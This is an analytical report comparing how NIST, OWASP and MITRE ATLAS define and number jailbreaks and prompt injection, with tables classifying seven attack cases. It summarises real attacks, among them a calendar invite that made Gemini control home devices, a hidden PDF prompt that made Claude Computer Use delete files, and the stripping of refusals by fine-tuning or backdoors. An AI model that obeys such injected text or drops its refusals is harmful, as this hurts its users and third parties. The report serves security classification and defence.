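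"LLM06" without a year has therefore had three meanings. It could refer to a chatbot that leaks customer records under the 2023 list, an assistant with permission to delete files it only needs to read under the 2025 list, or an attacker who runs up a company's computing bill under the 2026 list. Anyone comparing the number of LLM06 findings across these lists would be comparing unrelated problems.

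A document's date doesn't always show which edition of the list it follows. The revision history in OWASP (2024) dates the 2025 edition to 18 November 2024, so an assessment from December 2024 could follow either that edition or the 2023 one. OWASP's full labels include the year, as in LLM06:2025, but this helps only if people copy the whole label.

The numbers change because they are ranks. When OWASP decides that a risk has become more important, as it did with Excessive Agency in 2026, that risk moves up and others move down. For the first time, OWASP also gave records of real incidents some weight in the ranking.

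### Harmful output and fine-tuning

OWASP has no entry specifically for harmful output. Its 2025 list mentions harmful content as one possible result of prompt injection, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 entry does too. The other entries that deal with outputs cover different problems. Misinformation covers false or misleading output that seems credible, so it doesn't include malware that works as requested. Improper Output Handling covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it.

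If a model has no refusal training and writes malware for anyone who asks, none of the ten entries clearly applies, because nobody has manipulated the model and the people most at risk are outsiders the user plans to attack. If the user has to get past a refusal, the event falls under LLM01. That label describes only how the user got the answer, so it would also apply to a customer who manipulated a shop's assistant into writing a poem.

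OWASP's treatment of fine-tuning seems to have changed in 2026. The 2025 summary of Data and Model Poisoning describes manipulating training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. (Embedding data is text converted into lists of numbers so that a program can search it by meaning.) This manipulation sounds like sabotage of a model that someone else relies on. According to Respan, the 2026 entry, now LLM05, also covers using fine-tuning to strip a model's safety behavior.

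If Respan is right, OWASP has a numbered entry, LLM05, for something close to what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, which NIST's own index leaves out. It is less clear whether LLM05 covers every case. OWASP ranks risks to applications, such as the risk a company faces when it unknowingly builds a product on a model whose refusals somebody has removed. But a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals for private use has no application to protect. A developer of a model with public weights would worry most about that private use, and only the exact wording of the 2026 entry could show whether OWASP includes it.

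Account controls fit the list poorly as well. A customer who opens a new account after a ban has bypassed a safeguard, but no entry's title describes that act.

### A separate list for agents

OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list applies while a model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can use tools, keep memories between sessions and cause further effects by itself. Many incidents fall on the border between the two, and OWASP advises people to read both lists.

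OWASP's LLM and agentic lists can give the same attack different names. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a document, an assistant saves it to memory, and the assistant acts on it a week later. In the 2026 LLM list, this fits the widened LLM01, Prompt Injection. It may also fit LLM05, which Respan says now covers poisoning wherever an application takes in, retrieves or reuses data. In the agentic list, the title of ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", describes the same attack. One tester could therefore report a prompt injection and another a poisoning, each citing an OWASP entry. A reader used to NIST's vocabulary might take "poisoning" to mean that someone had tampered with the model or its training data, when the attacker had only changed what the assistant remembered.

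## How does MITRE ATLAS define a jailbreak?

MITRE ATLAS defines a jailbreak more broadly than NIST or OWASP does. In the July 2026 version of its data, MITRE (2026) describes an attacker who gets a language model to ignore or override its safety behavior and produce outputs it should withhold. The attacker can do this with prompts, or by changing the model's weights or safety mechanisms. MITRE treats the jailbreak as one step in a longer attack. It has used the identifier AML.T0054 for jailbreaks since 2023 but has rewritten the definition at least twice.

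### How ATLAS records an attack

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and a data file. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the file holds tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, and each release has a version number.

The July 2026 ATLAS data lists 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker may have. They include Initial Access (getting a first foothold) and Impact (disrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data). Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of network attacks. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning the target model or training a substitute to practise on.

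Some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its sub-technique for indirect injection. An ATLAS number, unlike an OWASP rank, stays with its technique when other entries are added or removed, but the technique's name can change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

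A case study breaks one attack down into the techniques the attacker used. MITRE labels each one an incident, such as a criminal operation, or an exercise, such as a demonstration by security researchers.

Since September 2025, techniques have also carried a maturity label, which describes the evidence that anyone has used them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
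- Demonstrated: the technique has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

The first two levels require the technique to have worked, but "Realized" only requires that somebody used it. MITRE's case studies include real attacks that failed. In one, the security firm Check Point found a malware prototype containing a prompt injection, apparently meant to fool AI malware detectors. The injection did not work on the models the firm tested, but MITRE still lists the case as an incident. A developer therefore cannot use a "Realized" label to estimate how often a technique succeeds.

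### Prompt injection in ATLAS

In MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an attacker writes malicious prompts that make a model "act in unintended ways", often by ignoring some of its original instructions. MITRE divides the technique into three forms:

- In a direct injection (AML.T0051.000), the attacker is a user of the model. The aim may be to gain a foothold in the system or to misuse the model itself, for example to generate harmful content.
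- In an indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), the model takes in the prompt through a separate channel, such as a website or a database.
- In a triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the prompt, which may have been there for some time.

The triggered form mostly concerns AI agents. A demonstration by the security firm SafeBreach fits it well. Its researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, which Google's assistant Gemini read when the victim asked about upcoming events. An ordinary reply from the victim later in the conversation then triggered the instructions. SafeBreach used this method to delete calendar events and control lights and windows in a connected home.

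MITRE labels direct injection "Realized" and the other two forms "Demonstrated".

A late 2024 export of the ATLAS data, which lists MITRE as the author, places prompt injection under the tactics Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. Those assignments may be out of date, because MITRE has since added separate entries for ways of delivering a prompt, such as Drive-by Compromise, in which a user or an agent visits a web page that contains the prompt. Report writers should take the tactics from the release they cite.

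### Jailbreaking in ATLAS

MITRE describes two ways to jailbreak a model. For prompts, it lists nine common strategies, including role-play, translation and gradual escalation over several messages. It also covers programs that automatically search for effective prompts.

The other route is to change the model itself. MITRE's examples are fine-tuning the model to reduce refusals, making targeted edits to its weights, adding adapters (small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behavior) and removing safety mechanisms such as guardrails. This route requires a model that anyone can download, or full access to a private one. It includes what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. On a literal reading, it also includes downloading a model that comes with a separate filter and switching the filter off.

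MITRE's recommended defences mostly address the first route. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak*, an independent website's copy of the AML.T0054 entry, lists three: guardrails that block harmful inputs, guidelines that instruct the model to refuse, and alignment training that makes the model itself safer. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the guardrails and guidelines and undo much of the alignment with further training, so a company that adopts all three defences is still exposed to the second route.

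Jailbreaking (AML.T0054) overlaps with direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), since MITRE lists generating harmful content as a purpose of both. A user who gets malware from a chatbot by asking for it as part of a story has used both techniques. MITRE gives no rule for choosing between them, and an analyst can record both.

### A step towards something else

MITRE describes jailbreaking as a step toward other goals. After jailbreaking a model, the attacker might make it reveal information, generate malicious commands or hold phishing conversations. If the model is an agent, the attacker might use its tools or turn it into a channel for sending commands to a compromised network. Both PromptRiskDB's copy and the 2024 export place the technique under two tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

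Privilege Escalation describes jailbreaks of agents well, because an attacker who cannot reach a company's database may be able to jailbreak an assistant that can. Defense Evasion fits less well, because MITRE defines that tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. Someone who talks a chatbot out of a refusal isn't necessarily hiding from anything, and the chatbot's developer may have a record of the whole conversation. In the jailbreak entry, MITRE broadens the term to include evading the model's own guidelines and guardrails.

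In ATLAS, the harm that a forbidden answer can do falls under a separate tactic, Impact. The 2024 export lists it there as the technique External Harms (AML.T0048), with sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and other harms. If someone jailbroke a chatbot to get a weapon recipe, the case would therefore need at least two entries, one for getting past the refusal and one for any harm that followed.

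Several neighbouring entries cover what an attacker does before the jailbreak or alongside it. *LLM Prompt Crafting* (AML.T0065) covers writing a prompt that gets past a particular system's defences and refining it until it works consistently. *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* (AML.T0068) covers hiding a prompt from people or filters, for example by encoding it. *Discover LLM System Information* (AML.T0069) covers finding out how a developer has instructed the model, which can help the attacker write a better prompt.

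These entries overlap. MITRE lists encoding as a form of obfuscation under AML.T0068 and as a jailbreak strategy under AML.T0054. If a tester encodes a forbidden request and the model answers it, she could reasonably report either ID or both, so two testers who ran identical attacks could publish different counts for each technique.

### One attack, step by step

In October 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer attacked Claude Computer Use, a version of Anthropic's model that can operate a computer. MITRE records the exercise as case study AML.CS0046. The researchers hid a prompt in a PDF file, and when a user asked Claude to work with the file, Claude ran a command that deleted the user's data.

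The table matches MITRE's description of the attack to entries in ATLAS. MITRE itself names the indirect injection, the jailbreak and the obfuscation. The other matches follow from the definitions, and MITRE's list of steps may divide the attack differently.

| What happened | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| The researchers wrote a prompt designed to get past Claude's defences | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) |
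| They disguised the harmful command by encoding it | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) |
| They put the prompt in a PDF, and Claude read it while working for the user | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The prompt got Claude to override its guardrails | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) |
| Claude used its command-line tool to run the command | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| The command deleted the user's files | The tactic Impact (AML.TA0011) |

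The attacker in this case was not the user, so the attack falls outside NIST's glossary definition of a jailbreak. ATLAS's definition does not require the attacker to be the user.

The researchers used one piece of text for both the injection and the jailbreak, but each had to succeed separately. Claude first had to treat words in a document as instructions, then carry out an instruction that its safeguards should have made it refuse. If Claude had ignored the PDF's instructions, that would have been evidence of resistance to indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), but not to jailbreaks (AML.T0054).

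The steps also show where other defences could have helped. Requiring the user to approve each command might have stopped the attack at the tool, even with the model fully under the attacker's control. OWASP now puts this kind of control first.

### How the definition of AML.T0054 changed

According to MITRE's data, AML.T0054 was created on 25 October 2023. Less than two weeks later, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had added a focus on generative AI to ATLAS. The table shows the definition in four later copies.

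| Copy | How the attacker does it | What counts as a jailbreak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A carefully crafted prompt injection | The model responds freely to any input | No label yet |
| April 2026 | An attack on the model's inputs or architecture | The model responds freely to input | Demonstrated |
| May 2026 | Prompts, or changes to weights or safety mechanisms | The model produces outputs it should withhold | Demonstrated |
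| July 2026 | The same as in May | The same as in May | Realized |

In the oldest of these copies, the jailbreak entry (AML.T0054) described a special use of prompt injection and linked to that technique's entry (AML.T0051). Under that definition, retraining a model to remove its refusals did not count as a jailbreak. Consistent with this, a September 2024 post from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) lists "LLM Jailbreaking" separately from a case about an unaligned model that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Its example of jailbreaking is an X user known as Pliny the Prompter, who publishes prompts that jailbreak new models.

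The April 2026 wording is still available on another independent website, in insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*. It divides jailbreaks into white-box attacks, including fine-tuning, and black-box attacks, which rely on prompts. "Architecture" was an odd word for white-box attacks, because in machine learning it means the design of a model, such as the number and arrangement of its layers, and fine-tuning changes the weights but not the design. The current definition refers to weights and safety mechanisms instead.

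MITRE has also lowered the threshold for a jailbreak. Under the older wordings, the attacker had to put the model into a state in which it would respond freely, past any controls. Under the current wording, the attacker only has to obtain outputs that the model should withhold, which could mean a single answer. The difference would have mattered in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic described the reported finding as narrow and non-universal. A narrow bypass hardly fits the 2024 definition but easily fits the current one, provided the model was supposed to withhold the answer.

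MITRE's own data confirms only the July 2026 wording, and the evidence for earlier versions comes from copies on other sites. PromptRiskDB's copy shows that MITRE had published the new definition by 19 May 2026. The 12 April copy is weaker evidence of when MITRE replaced the older wording, because a site can keep displaying outdated text. The 2024 wording may well be the original from 2023, but the copy dates from about a year after MITRE created the entry.

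The dates in MITRE's data don't help much in working out when the definition changed. AML.T0054 has a modification date of 27 May 2026, but PromptRiskDB already had the new definition eight days earlier. Nearly every other technique has the same modification date. Creation dates can be wrong too. MITRE announced the triggered form of prompt injection in September 2025, but its data gives a creation date of 4 November.

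The maturity label more likely changed because MITRE added a case study of a real attack. In May 2026, all four case studies that PromptRiskDB listed for AML.T0054 were exercises. On 30 June, MITRE added one on Storm-2139, a group that used stolen credentials to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and built tools to bypass its safeguards. The group's customers used the tools to make sexual images of celebrities without consent, among other things. This incident meets the definition of "Realized", although MITRE doesn't give a reason for the new label. Microsoft had first described the operation in January 2025, so criminals were using jailbreaks more than a year before the label changed.

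### Why the identifier alone is not enough

Suppose the developer of a model with public weights reports that it withstood every AML.T0054 attack in a test of 1,000 prompts. This claim is complete, though perhaps optimistic, under the 2024 definition, but under the current one it omits attacks by people who download the model and retrain it. Even if the developer tested carefully and reported honestly, readers using different definitions would come away with different ideas of what the model can resist.

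Readers can also make the opposite mistake. A security firm that removes the refusals from a downloaded model could now report a successful AML.T0054 attack, and a reader who remembers the older definition would assume the firm had found a prompt that works on the public chatbot. The chatbot's operator would then look for a problem it could fix by changing its filters, even though the attack never involved its service.

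A version number would remove much of this ambiguity. MITRE numbered older releases in the style of 5.0.0 and the July 2026 release as 2026.07, so a tester could write "AML.T0054, ATLAS 2026.07". This matters more now that MITRE updates ATLAS every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the monthly updates and reports that the collaboration helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. As with OWASP's lists, a safeguard report's publication date doesn't reliably show which version the testers used.

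The current ATLAS entry covers both prompts and changed weights under one identifier, with no sub-techniques to separate them. A tester who cites the identifier and version number still has to state which of the two the attack used.

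## Where do the three sets of definitions conflict?

NIST, OWASP and MITRE use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" for overlapping but different sets of attacks. Classifying the same seven cases under each scheme shows four disagreements about jailbreaks: whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection, whether it has to come from the user, whether changing a model's weights counts, and whether the category describes the attacker's goal, the method or a risk to an application. Some of these disagreements change how many jailbreaks a tester would count, while others mostly change the label.

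### Seven cases under three schemes

The table uses the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's 2025 list and the July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS. "Stated" means the body's text describes this kind of attack under that label. "Inferred" means the label follows from the wording of a definition, but the body doesn't discuss such a case.

| Case | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
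| (a) A user persuades a chat model with no system prompt to give information it should withhold | Jailbreak (stated) | LLM01 Prompt Injection (stated) | LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054 (stated) |
| (b) A user overrides a shop's system prompt to get a discount | Direct prompt injection (stated) | LLM01, direct (stated) | Direct prompt injection, AML.T0051.000 (stated) |
| (c) Hidden text in a web page makes an agent send out private data | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 (stated) | LLM01, indirect (stated) | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 (stated) |
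| (d) Hidden text in a document makes a model produce prohibited content | Indirect prompt injection (stated), not a jailbreak (inferred) | LLM01, indirect (stated), and a jailbreak (inferred) | AML.T0051.001 (stated) and AML.T0054 (inferred) |
| (e) Someone fine-tunes a model with public weights until it stops refusing | Fine-tuning circumvention, no number (stated) | No clear entry (inferred) | AML.T0054 (stated) |
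| (f) A backdoor planted in training switches refusals off | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023, with a trigger that acts as a jailbreak (stated) | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning (stated) | AML.T0054 (inferred) |
| (g) A user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless | Jailbreak (inferred) | LLM01, doubtful (inferred) | AML.T0054, doubtful (inferred) |

NIST, OWASP and MITRE agree that the cases of the shop customer and the agent that leaks private data are both prompt injection. In each, the attacker adds text that competes with the instructions of someone the application trusts more. OWASP gives similar examples, including a web page whose hidden instructions cause a model to leak the user's private conversation.

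The extra labels still differ. NIST adds privacy compromise as the goal of the leak, and an OWASP user might add Sensitive Information Disclosure. According to a note hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, OWASP's separate list for agents ranks "Agent Goal Hijacking" first. That title would also fit the leaking agent.

The shop customer may also have carried out a jailbreak in NIST's sense. Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts among an owner's technical restrictions, so a customer who gets round an instruction never to offer discounts has evaded a restriction on the model's outputs. But they also list integrity as a possible goal of direct prompting attacks, and their example is an attacker who manipulates an agent's use of tools. Getting the assistant to issue a voucher through the shop's software fits that description better. OWASP and MITRE tie jailbreaks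 to safety, which a pricing rule hardly concerns, although MITRE also mentions "guardrails", which could include such a rule.

The split task is the hardest case to place, partly because "splitting" has several meanings. Vassilev and colleagues use "payload splitting" to mean breaking a sensitive word into fragments that refusal training may not cover. OWASP's scenario of the same name also splits text rather than the task itself. A job applicant uploads a CV that contains pieces of a malicious prompt, which combine when a model evaluates the candidate.

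The closest match is the gradual escalation that MITRE lists as a jailbreak strategy, in which harmless opening messages lead step by step across a policy boundary. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same approach in their account of Crescendo. Such a conversation ends with an answer that the model should have withheld, but someone who asks five ordinary questions in separate conversations may never get a forbidden answer. The harm arises when they combine the answers. Under NIST's glossary, this would still be a jailbreak if the user meant to get around a restriction. MITRE's definition requires outputs that the model should withhold, so five permitted answers don't clearly meet it. They don't fit OWASP's definition well either, because the model behaved normally each time.

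### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST treats the two as overlapping categories, and MITRE lists them as separate techniques that one attack can combine. Willison regards them as different problems. By his test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a user who jailbreaks a bare chat model has not carried out a prompt injection, but OWASP puts that attack in its prompt injection category, LLM01.

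Sander Schulhoff held a view close to OWASP's until early 2024. He explained on Learn Prompting that he had thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case of tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service. He changed his mind after an exchange on X about a new attack Goodside had shown, which used invisible text. Pliny the Prompter questioned whether the attack was a prompt injection, and Willison replied with his distinction.

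The main argument for separating jailbreaks from prompt injection is that they tend to harm different people and need different defences. An indirect prompt injection often harms the system's own user, while any victim of a jailbreak is usually outside the conversation. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers monitor for direct attacks and ban users who appear malicious, but banning someone whose agent has read a malicious web page would punish the victim. For indirect attacks, they suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted material only through a well-defined interface. Those measures do little to stop a user who only wants a harmful answer.

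The software-testing company Promptfoo similarly argues that prompt injection exploits the way an application processes outside data, while jailbreaking exploits weaknesses in the model's safety training. It blames several breaches in 2025 on organisations that defended against both in the same way. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in the subject, and the breaches are weak evidence because a team that had named the attack correctly might have had no better defence.

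The usual reply is that prompt injection and jailbreaking exploit the same weakness. Language models do not keep instructions separate from data, and according to Respan, OWASP notes in its 2026 entry that they have no clean equivalent to the standard fix for SQL injection. On this view, a model that follows instructions in a malicious web page and one that abandons a refusal fail in the same way, because both give text more authority than it should have.

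The role-confusion experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell support part of this reply. In an example Willison discusses, a request for help making a drug included text imitating the model's own reasoning, and some models complied despite their training. Most people would call this a jailbreak, but it worked because the models mistook the imitation for their own reasoning.

The shared explanation, that models don't reliably separate text by author, accounts for prompt injection and jailbreaks that fake authority, but not for jailbreaks that exploit gaps in refusal training. A model that always knew who had written each piece of text could ignore instructions in web pages, so the agent would not leak its user's data. It would still have to decide what to tell its own user, and a request in a language that its refusal training had covered poorly might still succeed. A model that refused every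 dangerous request but could not tell authors apart would refuse the drug request, but it could still forward private emails, because forwarding an email is not normally dangerous.

OWASP's grouping is still reasonable for its readers, who build applications and may find one entry on manipulated inputs easier to act on than two. Some defences also cover both kinds of attack, such as the detection models Vassilev and colleagues mention, which are designed to catch direct and indirect attacks. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* takes a middle position, describing two distinct techniques that can each enable the other. That fits HiddenLayer's attack on Claude Computer Use, which needed both.

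NIST does not always separate prompt injection from jailbreaking as clearly as its glossary does. In the 2025 edition, a diagram of how companies typically connect a language model to other software includes the label "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking", with role-play as an example. That label fits OWASP's use of the terms.

This disagreement affects a tester's totals for prompt injection. A total based on OWASP's definition can include attempts to talk a bare model out of a refusal, which NIST's glossary excludes. If the tester lists those attempts separately, readers can classify them under either definition, and the disagreement is only about naming.

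### Does a jailbreak have to come from the user?

NIST's glossary requires the attacker to be the system's user. MITRE's definition and OWASP's 2025 definition don't, though OWASP's 2026 edition may have moved closer to NIST. According to Respan, direct injections in the 2026 edition can also come from someone with the user's access path, so someone who has taken over a customer's account could carry out a jailbreak.

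This disagreement changes how many jailbreaks a tester reports. Suppose she gets an assistant to produce prohibited content ten times by typing requests and ten times by hiding text in documents that the assistant reads. Under NIST's definition, she would report ten jailbreaks and ten indirect prompt injections, but under MITRE's she would report twenty jailbreaks, ten of which also involved indirect prompt injection. A company that looked only at the NIST jailbreak count would miss half the times its assistant failed to refuse.

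NIST's division has the advantage of showing the company where the attack came in. A filter that checks only what users type would miss the text in the documents. MITRE's division suits someone who wants to know how often the refusals failed, whoever was responsible. A tester can serve both readers by recording who supplied the text and what the model did.

NIST and OWASP could also disagree on whether an injection is direct or indirect, even when they agree on what happened. For example, a user might write a manipulative prompt in a file and upload it to a chatbot. In NIST's glossary (Vassilev et al.), an indirect prompt injection works through control of an outside resource, not through input from the user. The user supplied this file, so the attack is direct and can be a jailbreak. OWASP's 2025 entry calls an injection indirect when the model accepts input from external sources "such as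 websites or files", which makes the same upload indirect on a literal reading.

### Does changing the weights count?

Only MITRE counts a model retrained to stop refusing as jailbroken. NIST classifies this retraining as fine-tuning circumvention, and according to Respan and Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list puts it under Data and Model Poisoning.

Each definition deals poorly with some ways of changing a model. NIST's glossary entry covers fine-tuning, but MITRE also lists targeted edits to the weights, which may not involve fine-tuning. NIST's concept of model control would include such edits but does not name the attack.

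MITRE's entry describes changes to a model as something attackers do to open-source models or to models they have gained full access to. That description leaves out a customer who pays to fine-tune a company's closed model, because the company keeps the weights and runs the training. NIST's idea of model control explicitly covers this customer. MITRE's opening definition probably does too, since it mentions modifying model weights in general, but an analyst would have to choose which of the entry's two sentences to follow.

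MITRE has a good reason to include altered weights in its definition. A clever prompt and a modified model can both produce an answer that the developer meant to withhold, and someone assessing the harm may not care which one the attacker used. But the two require very different responses. A company can update a filter when a new prompt starts to circulate, but it can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

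Counting both successful prompts and altered models as jailbreaks also leaves the tester without a consistent unit. A successful prompt may produce one answer, but a successful round of fine-tuning can produce a model that rarely refuses anyone, and MITRE notes that people share such models in public registries. None of the three schemes has a rule for whether to count such a model as one jailbreak, one per person who downloads it, or one per forbidden answer. A total that adds altered models to successful prompts therefore means little, even if the tester follows MITRE's definition exactly.

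### Goal, method or application risk?

NIST groups attacks by what the attacker wants, MITRE by what the attacker does, and OWASP by the weakness in the application. The three descriptions are compatible for most attacks. When hidden text in a document gets a model to write malware, the goal is misuse, the methods are indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking, and the weakness is LLM01. A record with a column for each scheme could hold all three descriptions, so to that extent the disagreement is about naming.

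The three definitions don't clearly cover safeguard failures that happen when nobody is attacking. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks an ordinary question and the model's answer includes a detail it should have withheld. A developer would want to know about this failure, but NIST's definition of a jailbreak requires an intention to get around a restriction, and MITRE's requires an adversary, so neither applies. OWASP's 2025 entry covers unintentional injections, but the input has to alter the model's behavior, and it is debatable whether a plain question does that. Reports that use these definitions could easily omit the failure.

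Sorting by application risk also makes OWASP's incident figures hard to interpret. For the 2026 edition, according to Respan, the project collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that contained enough detail. These incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a community vote counted for the other three quarters. Practitioners' votes put prompt injection first, although the incident count alone would have left it out of the top ten. The project's leaders attribute this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

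They may be right, but the low count could also result from how incidents are categorised. When a web page makes an agent leak customer records, a database may record the leak without its cause. The incident could then be classified as Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency and not counted as prompt injection. Neither Respan nor Invicti reports how the project handled incidents that fit several entries. The low count alone can't establish Invicti's claim that the defences are working.

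### How many jailbreaks are there?

If each of the seven cases happened once, testers following the three schemes would report different numbers of jailbreaks. The next table is for a scenario in which somebody types the backdoor's trigger, and the bare chat model and the document case each yield one forbidden answer while the model's other refusals still work.

| Scheme | Counts as a jailbreak | Depends on the reading | Total |
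|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Bare chat model, backdoor, split task | Shop discount | 3 or 4 |
| OWASP, 2025 | Backdoor | Bare chat model, hidden text in a document | 1 to 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Bare chat model, hidden text in a document, fine-tuned model, backdoor | Split task | 4 or 5 |

Only the backdoor counts under all three schemes on every reading, though it is probably not the first thing people think of when they hear "jailbreak". It counts even if OWASP's "entirely" is read strictly, because the trigger switches off all the refusals at once.

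NIST and MITRE disagree about the document because of the rule on who the attacker is, and about the fine-tuned model because of the rule on weights. OWASP's minimum is low because of the word "entirely". Whether the split task counts depends on whether a jailbreak is defined by what an attacker intends or by what a model does, so in this case the difference between a goal and a method does affect the count.

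People have argued most about whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. That question accounts for none of the differences in the table, but it affects how many of the seven cases count as prompt injections. Under NIST's glossary, three do: the shop discount, the web page and the document. OWASP and MITRE would add at least the bare chat model, because both describe getting harmful content from a model as a possible result or purpose of prompt injection.

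### Bypasses that no scheme names clearly

Some attacks defeat a safeguard by changing how a model chooses its words, without a manipulative prompt or a change to the weights. Many services let users adjust these settings, for instance to make the model's choices more random or to raise the probability of particular words. Vassilev and colleagues recommend limiting access to such settings because they can make some attacks more effective, but the 2025 edition has no name for attacks that use them. Read literally, NIST's definition of a direct prompting attack would include them because they go through query access, although the word "prompting" suggests otherwise. MITRE's jailbreak entry doesn't clearly cover a change of settings either.

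Splitting a harmful task among several accounts or several companies' models is another example. Vassilev and colleagues recommend logging user activity, which could help a developer notice five suspicious questions from one customer. If the customer asks each question on a different service, no developer sees more than one. Each model may have behaved as its owner intended, and a tester who examined the models one at a time would find nothing wrong.

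The definitions also poorly cover safeguards that work after the model has answered. Vassilev and colleagues list watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content to make it traceable, among the measures that may reduce misuse. They also report that researchers have attacked watermarks with high success rates. Removing a watermark has no entry in NIST's index, and it doesn't meet any of the three definitions of a jailbreak, since the model has already produced its answer and that answer may have been acceptable.

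A false identity can defeat a safeguard without any technical skill. Suppose a developer gives vetted security researchers a version of its model that refuses less often, and somebody gets in with forged credentials. This person can ask for attack code in plain words, and the model will respond as its developer intended it to respond to a researcher. The attacker has deceived whoever checked the credentials, not the model. If the person had instead told the public chatbot that they were a researcher, that would be an attempt to get past a refusal with words, which NIST and MITRE would both treat as a jailbreak.

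NIST's 2025 edition mentions identity verification only as a defence that may make monitoring more effective. Its examples of "technical restrictions" don't include identity checks, so it is unclear whether defeating one counts as misuse enablement. None of the ten titles on OWASP's list describes defeating an identity check. MITRE's ATLAS is the most likely to cover the intrusion, because it also catalogues attack steps outside the model, and its case study of Storm-2139 includes the use of stolen credentials. But stealing a customer's credentials is different from obtaining genuine ones under a false name, and the jailbreak entry doesn't fit, because the model was meant to give that account those answers. A safeguard report that counted only jailbreaks would record no failure, even though the attacker now had access to the developer's most permissive model.

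## Can a finding be translated from one scheme into another?

A security team that records attacks under MITRE ATLAS may have to report them to a customer who asks for OWASP categories. OWASP publishes two tables that connect its lists with other frameworks, and several volunteers have published their own. These tables are good for finding related material but poor for converting labels, because many of their links join an attack to a relevant precaution, and those that join two attacks rarely join equivalent ones. A tester who has kept a full description of an attack can classify it again under any scheme, but the label alone is often not enough.

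### What OWASP's tables link

One of OWASP's tables is Appendix A of the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2025 edition put links to other frameworks inside each entry. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each. The nine frameworks serve different purposes, so a link from Prompt Injection (LLM01) can mean different things depending on the framework.

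| Frameworks in Appendix A | What an entry describes | What a link from LLM01 can tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK | Something an attacker does | Which techniques an attacker might use |
| MITRE CWE | A type of flaw in software or hardware | Which flaw in the product lets the attack work |
| NIST AI 600-1, and OWASP's lists for agents and for data security | A risk | Which other risks are related |
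| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Something an organisation should do | Which precautions are relevant |
| OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System | How severe a flaw is | How to rate the finding |

ATLAS is the only one of the nine that catalogues jailbreaking as a separate attack. The others can still help a security team, but a link to them doesn't mean that two labels are equivalent.

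OWASP says on its download page that the 2026 list maps risks to "NIST", but does not name a document. Cyber Security News and Invicti both identify the documents as the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1. The first sets out what an organisation should do about AI risk, under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The second applies that framework to generative AI. Neither is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which contains NIST's definition of a jailbreak and the NISTAML numbers. OWASP's mapping therefore has no column where a tester could look up a NISTAML number, and a vendor can truthfully say that its findings "map to NIST" without having used NIST's definitions of attacks.

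OWASP's other table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), is much larger. Published on 1 September, it maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST, ISO, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. A control is a measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk. OWASP suggests using the Crosswalk to see which controls address a risk, look for gaps in coverage and turn its advice into a compliance programme.

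For those purposes, a link only has to be relevant. A company showing an auditor how it manages prompt injection needs to know which requirements apply, and it doesn't matter that a legal duty is a different kind of thing from an attack. The same link is misleading if someone reads it as a translation.

A link to ATLAS can point to an attack technique or a mitigation, because ATLAS lists both. An unofficial blog post, *Mapping MITRE ATLAS Mitigations OWASP Top 10 LLMs*, matches LLM01 with GenAI Guardrails (AML.M0020), a defence. Someone who skims the code could mistake the defence for an attack and record it as one.

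### CWE, ISO, ETSI and the Coalition for Secure AI

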